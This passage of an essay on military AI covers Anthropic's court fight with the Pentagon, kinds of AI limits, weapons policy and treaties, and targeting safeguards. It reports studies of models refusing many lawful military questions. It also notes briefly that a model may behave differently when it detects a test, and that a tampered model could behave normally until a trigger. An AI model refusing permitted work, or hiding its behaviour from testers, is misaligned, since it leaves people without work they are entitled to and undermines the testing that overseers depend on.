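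The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts explained the same events differently. Lin thought Anthropic's speech had provoked the punishment, while the majority thought the company's refusal of a contract term had. The evidence fits both explanations, because Anthropic refused publicly and Hegseth attacked its terms and its "arrogance" in the same post. Worry about the software could easily explain why Claude was removed from the Pentagon's own systems, but it is much harder to see how it explains why Hegseth forbade contractors to do even unrelated business with Anthropic.

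The war also influenced the appeals court, which on 8 April refused to suspend the designation, when the fighting with Iran was still recent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". If courts defer most to the military during a war, when companies are under the most pressure to drop their limits, they are unlikely to protect those limits at that time.

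On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to narrower threats. The court had not ruled on the request as of 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

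### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is about democracy, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. If every supplier added its own rules, soldiers would also have to remember which software they could use for which mission. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but even an occasional need for permission could be dangerous when a commander has three minutes to stop a missile.

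Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how Claude fails. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "edge cases, and failure modes". Aircraft makers tell air forces how fast a plane can fly before its wings fail, and few people would say this usurps the government's authority. Hegseth's order shows why such warnings matter, because a lawful use can still be beyond what the software does reliably.

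This argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons much better than the one on surveillance. Anthropic claimed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a technical failure. But its main objection was that surveillance would work too well and that the law allowed too much of it. That is a political judgement, on which the company has no special expertise. The case for the surveillance limit rests instead on the argument about coups and repression, that a government should not be able to remove every check on itself by finding helpers who never refuse. Anthropic is a questionable guardian of that check because it also wants to sell its products, but a government that writes the rules for its own surveillance is a questionable guardian too.

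The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Lin and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and Amodei offered to help it switch. Both sides also argued that AI is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". This unpredictability is a reason for the Pentagon to be wary of Claude, and it is also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. The same concern applies equally to the models that would replace Claude.

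Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. They are not quite contradictory, since losing a supplier does more harm to an army that depends on it heavily. But the army can prepare for that loss by keeping a second supplier ready, without calling the first a security risk.

### What a limit consists of

People often speak of an AI system's "guardrails" as if they were all one thing. The limits in this dispute took several forms, and some are much easier to change than others. The times in this table are rough estimates:

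| Limit | What it is | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | A promise by the customer | Both parties | A day, once they agree |
| Usage policy | The company's own rules, which contracts often include | The company | A day |
| Technical block | Separate software that checks requests or answers and can stop them | Whoever runs the system | Hours or days |
| Trained refusal | A tendency to decline certain requests, learned in training | Mainly the developer, in a new version | Weeks or months |

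The limits on Anthropic's two excluded uses were the weakest kind. Lin found that the policy for military users was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. In the commercial version of Claude, software can step in when it detects a harmful request, but the version for national security customers only records a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. If a commander had broken the contract in an emergency, the company might never have found out.

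A contract term is therefore the easiest limit to abandon in a war, since the parties can sign it away or ignore it. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its terms. A trained refusal lasts longer because it is part of the model that soldiers already have. A military in a hurry would probably switch to another model rather than wait for a new version, but switching also takes time. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

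Trained refusals are also more worrying for an army because they are durable. Officers can read a contract before a war, but they may discover a trained refusal only when the model declines to help. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), which covered a July hearing live, reports the government's worry that guardrails it did not know about could endanger soldiers and civilians. Thorough testing before deployment would reduce this danger, and the Pentagon already tests each new version of Claude, but no test can cover every question that might come up in a war.

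### How often models refuse military questions

The appeals court noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. The one example Lin discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control, a civilian agency using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured refusals more systematically. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that they thought soldiers would commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers put them to 31 public models, including these:

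| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

In most of the remaining cases, the models avoided the question or returned nothing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave a blank response 12.8 percent of the time, probably because a separate technical block stopped it. Small changes in how a model runs can matter as much as who made it. One version of Grok 4.1 refused 42 percent of the questions when it answered directly and 83 percent when it reasoned first.

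The veterans chose questions that seemed likely to cause trouble, so GPT-5.2's 95 percent refusal rate does not apply to an officer's questions in general. If only 2 percent of a headquarters' questions were of this kind, and the model answered all the others, it would refuse about 1.9 percent of all its questions. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for military users and benefits if general-purpose models look unsuitable. They keep the questions private, so outsiders cannot judge whether some of the refusals were sensible.

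In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked a different kind of question and found almost no refusals. They gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and no model refused more than 1.7 percent of them. The researchers had checked that the questions avoided violence, which probably explains much of the difference. Some of the few refusals were of questions containing ordinary military terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent".

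Wrong answers were more common than refusals. The best models scored about 95 percent, with around 24 wrong answers out of 519, and the worst scored 81 percent. A wrong answer about proportionality may be more dangerous than a refusal, because an officer who gets no answer at least knows to ask a lawyer.

Both studies count every refusal as a failure. But soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a model that refused only those orders would not break a promise to allow any lawful use. Neither set of questions was designed to include such orders, so the results cannot show whether a model that answers nearly everything would also help with a massacre.

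## Rules and technical limits on military AI

A company's terms bind only its customers, and a customer as powerful as the Pentagon can refuse them. Governments and armed forces also limit themselves through policies, treaties, public promises, and locks or timers in their equipment. Each of these limits addresses only some of the pressures of war, and the people it restrains can often suspend it.

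### The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on weapons that choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version from 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which may mean judging only once, before activation. It does not ban any kind of weapon. The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither version explains what levels are "appropriate". According to CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, the phrase about human judgment has been a central part of the US position in United Nations talks.

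Under the directive, three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before full development begins, and again before troops receive it. They must confirm that the weapon will stay within the time and area the commander intended, and will stop or request operator input if it cannot. Before the second approval, the officials must also confirm that operators can switch the weapon off and that testers have tried it under realistic conditions. If engineers later change the software substantially, or commanders want to use the weapon against very different targets, it needs new approvals.

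Supervised defences such as the Phalanx gun do not need these approvals if they guard against sudden or massed attacks and fire at objects, not people. Drones that only home in on a target the pilot has picked are also exempt. That target may be a particular formation of tanks, but a drone that looks for any tank of a certain model counts as autonomous.

The approvals restrain the race between armies by slowing the introduction of weapons that nobody understands well. The deputy defence secretary can waive them for "urgent military need", so they would probably be the first part of the policy to be dropped in a major war. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate rules on testing and human judgement. Only Pentagon officials enforce the directive, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*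 notes that the directive also does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

### Software that only advises

Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover Maven's target lists. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call this a critical gap because such software shapes a decision before any person makes it. The directive therefore covers a weapon that ranks targets for its operator but not a program that ranks the same targets on a staff officer's screen.

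Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. Under their proposal, a named person would be accountable for each engagement that relied on such a system, and people would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The systems would keep readable records of their reasoning, and lawyers would review the systems as they review weapons.

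The law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement apply to every strike, whatever software was used to propose it, so the gap is smaller than it may sound. But those rules did not prevent what happened at Minab. The records are probably the most useful of the proposals, because the US military has said that it cannot tell which of its strikes relied on machine learning. A duty to review carefully achieves little if reviewers have only a minute per target, and naming an accountable person may then only decide in advance who takes the blame.

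In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which does cover decision-support systems. The declaration is a statement of good practice and is not legally binding. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. It says states should train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limitations and are less prone to automation bias.

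Training can make people more or less likely to trust a system. It may have helped the West Point cadets resist wrong advice, but it taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust their system. The clause does not mention algorithm aversion. An officer who understands the software perfectly may still have a superior who demands more targets. Each state judges its own compliance. Officers keep what they have learned when a war starts, but an army with heavy losses may have to replace them with people who took a shorter course.

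### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, agreed to start drafting rules on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. The parties have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons existing law forbids and which ones states can permit but regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

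The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

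Russia is right that the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to autonomous weapons. But lawyers disagree about what those rules require of the person who activates one. A treaty could settle this by limiting what the weapons may target and where and for how long they may operate. Governments can adopt voluntary norms quickly, but those are also the easiest rules to drop when a war is going badly.

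In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons had become common, and the United States, Russia and China have all accepted the ban. This is an encouraging precedent, but armies gave up little, whereas an autonomous drone that keeps working under jamming is valuable to them. Legro attributes the restraint on gas to armies having little use for it, and by that reasoning a ban on autonomous weapons would be much weaker.

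Countries can abandon a weapons ban when a threat grows. By February 2026, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty's terms do not let a country withdraw during a war.

A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check than a ban on mines, because a Kargu-2 drone looks the same whether a person or software chooses its target. A treaty can relieve the pressure to match the enemy only if each side believes the other is complying, and an army that cannot inspect its enemy's software has reason to assume the enemy is breaking the ban.

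### Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements, which differ in what they cover:

| State | Year | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
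| Britain, France and Pakistan | 2024 | Human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role", under strict oversight by the highest leadership |
| China | 2025 | People take ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons are under human control |
| India | 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" |

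Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The states have not agreed on definitions of terms such as "human control" and are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also describes the lack of agreed definitions.

Leaders would probably keep these promises in a major war even without enforcement, because few want to give up the launch decision when their own survival may depend on it. The most likely exception is a leader who expects to die before making it. Soviet leaders built Perimeter for that reason, but it left the launch to a few officers in a bunker, so even this system might satisfy most of the statements in the table.

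The promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons do little about false alarms. People controlled American nuclear weapons throughout the alerts of 1979 and 1980, and the danger came from false data on their screens. A president who ordered a strike because of a mistaken AI assessment would also be in control of the decision. The word "informing" in the American, British, French and Pakistani commitments could cover such an assessment, if those governments agreed on what a human must do to check it.

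### A stricter proportionality test

None of these policies limits how many lawful targets an army may strike. Shereshevsky and Shany's proposal comes closest. As Shereshevsky describes it, the law could presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or it could permit AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets.

The two versions would have different effects in the example of 18,250 targets a year with two expected deaths at each. A threshold of five deaths would prevent the worst single strikes, but it would not stop any of these, so the total would still be 36,500 deaths. If the law instead allowed strikes only on high-value targets, and one in ten qualified, the total would fall to 3,650. This version depends on what counts as "high-value", which Shereshevsky acknowledges is difficult to define, and an army at war would be tempted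 to define it broadly.

The proposal may also reward an enemy who hides among civilians. If the enemy knew the threshold was five, a commander could protect a rocket launcher by moving six people into the house beside it. Using civilians as shields is a war crime, but that may not deter a commander who is losing. The present rule also gives some protection, because more civilians make a strike harder to justify, but it sets no number. Shereshevsky accepts that the proposal would succeed only if it did not encourage the use of human shields. Keeping the threshold secret would help only until the enemy worked it out from which sites the other side left alone.

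Armies have used thresholds for civilian deaths before. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that the secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had approved them all. Israel's military loosened its own limits on the first day of the war in Gaza. A threshold in law would be harder to change, but a court could enforce it only if it knew which strikes had relied on AI. Another objection, one of principle, is that an army with accurate software would have to meet a stricter test than one with careless analysts.

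### Limits inside the targeting process

Some military writers expect little from international rules. Annett (2026), a researcher at the US National Defense University, argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that acting fast gives a greater advantage than slowly developing norms. Annett thinks legal and ethical limits work better when built into the software, screens and command procedures than as an occasional outside review. Annett also wants people to exercise authority "at machine speed", which is hard to reconcile with the time a judgement about civilians takes. But the argument for building in limits is a good one, and the Minab strike supports it, since commanders were able to bypass a warning in the databases.

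An expiry date on target data would turn that warning into a block. The software would withhold old entries from strike planners until an analyst had confirmed them with a recent image. If 1 percent of listed sites change their use each year, about 96 of 1,000 entries last checked ten years ago would now be wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). If analysts had checked them three months ago, only two or three would be wrong. Rechecking 1,000 sites at half an hour each would take 20 analysts about two twelve-hour shifts.

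The evidence for expiry dates comes from disasters such as Minab and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, not from trials. In a long war, commanders would certainly demand a way around the block. The software could allow exceptions but require a senior officer to sign for each one, which would leave a record for investigators.

If the number of targets per reviewer is capped, an army that wants to strike more targets must add reviewers or wait. If each target takes at least half an hour, a reviewer can check at most 24 in a twelve-hour shift, and 20 reviewers can check 480. An army that wanted to strike 1,000 targets in a day would need 42 reviewers.

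The experiments with cadets were too short to test such a cap, but there is a precedent in medicine. US federal rules forbid laboratory staff to examine more than 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours. Congress passed the underlying law in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked staff had missed cancers. As in target review, the staff look for a rare but serious problem among many normal cases. However, a laboratory can lose its licence for breaking the rule, while an army enforces its own cap. An army could also nominally meet the cap by appointing reviewers with little training.

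A second check can catch many of the errors that the first one misses. If each of two reviewers independently catches 80 percent of errors, 4 percent get through both. Ten errors on a target list would then lead to 0.4 wrong strikes on average, instead of two with a single reviewer. The false alarm of June 1980 is good evidence for this kind of check, because NORAD's sensors showed that it was false, but repeated reviews failed at Minab.

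To make the second check independent, the reviewer should receive the coordinates and a new image, but not the first analyst's conclusion. This would also protect against groupthink and automation bias, because the reviewer would have no earlier answer to agree with. Checking this way doubles the work, which is a serious problem for a military that has already lost many of its targeting specialists. Software that compares each site with public maps could do part of it.

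### Delay and recall

A delay before an irreversible act allows time for fear and anger to subside and for errors to be found. A slightly longer wait would probably have saved the British Tornado in 2003. But a delay is safe only when waiting does little harm. An attack on a naval compound can wait until tomorrow, but a ship may have only seconds to stop a missile. Putting nuclear missiles on submarines makes it easier to wait.

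Armed forces may disable a safeguard that slows them down, even a physical one. In 1962 the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with locks that open only with a code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, wrote that the Strategic Air Command later set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and kept it there until 1977, so that the lock would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

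A government that can recall a weapon can prepare for an attack without committing itself. American bomber crews who started their engines during a false alarm in 1980 could switch them off again, but nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. The United States does not equip its missiles to self-destruct on command after a wartime launch, partly because an enemy might learn to send the signal. Designers of autonomous drones face the same risk, and jamming may also block a recall order when the operator most needs it.

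A timer can disable a weapon even when there is no radio link to it. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines banned drifting mines unless they became harmless within an hour after those who laid them lost control of them. Under rules adopted in 1996, at least 90 percent of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup mechanism, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Engineers can test a weapon against these figures, but not against a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

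Similar rules could require a loitering munition to disarm itself after an hour or on leaving a set area. Such a limit has a reasonable chance of lasting through a major war, because an army does not want live weapons left where its own troops may soon advance. But it would not protect people inside the area during that hour.

### Testing a model many times

An army that tests a language model only a few times before using it for advice will learn little about it. Jensen and colleagues tested eight models, which often changed their answers, and recommend repeating each question, shuffling the options and changing the country. They also recommend independent tests of the complete system, with the instructions, documents and tools that its users will have, because it may behave differently from the model alone.

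Five identical answers are weak evidence that a model will always give that answer. A model that answers differently 45 percent of the time would still give its usual answer all five times in about one test out of 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To be equally sure that a model recommends a nuclear strike less than 1 percent of the time, testers would need about 300 runs with no such recommendation (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

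Repeated testing is particularly important for models that answer inconsistently. About DeepSeek, 78 percent of its nuclear threats and strikes came on prompts that it also answered more mildly, so a tester who ran each prompt only once could easily have missed them. But a consistent model is not necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

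Tests can also miss some problems no matter how many times they are run. A model may behave differently if it detects a test, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when engineers change a weapon's software, but not when they change software that only gives advice. War would add pressure to install new versions quickly. Still, a computer can run most of these tests in hours, so an army has less excuse to skip them than to skip a slow human review.

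### Whether calculation crowds out judgement

Renic (2026) argues in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that even accurate software may harm decisions about war if it draws attention away from questions that no calculation can answer. The argument concerns the decision to use force, not the choice of targets. The just war tradition holds that a government should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success. Some recent theorists add that it should avoid limited strikes that are likely to escalate. Both rules seem suited to software that estimates probabilities.

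Renic's main objection is that wars have no common measure of success. For Ukraine, success might mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory it has lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. Past wars are a poor guide to the odds of success if the people who fought them had different goals. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, good software would have correctly predicted a quick military victory, but the country collapsed afterward. In Vietnam, American officials measured progress by counting enemy dead and underestimated how long the other side was willing to fight.

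One reply is that people have judged wars badly without AI, and Renic concedes this, calling the human record "dismal". Leaders have often overestimated their chances of victory, and in February 2022 both Russian and Western experts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political experts over about two decades and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that simple statistical rules did better than the experts. Software also has no desire for revenge, as Arkin argued of robots.

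This reply is convincing about forecasts but not about aims. A program might estimate the chance of taking a city better than a general can, but that estimate can't settle whether the city is worth 10,000 lives. Language models are also less detached than the reply implies, since their advice on nuclear weapons changed with the country they were advising. The Vietnam example supports both sides, because the officials who relied on body counts were people, but their mistake was treating a number as the purpose of the war.

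Renic wants governments to keep some "slack" in these decisions, meaning time for political, legal and moral argument even when it is inefficient. This time is hardest to preserve when leaders think an attack is coming, but part of the argument can take place earlier. In peacetime, before seeing any forecast, a cabinet could write down what it would count as success and which measures it would refuse to take.
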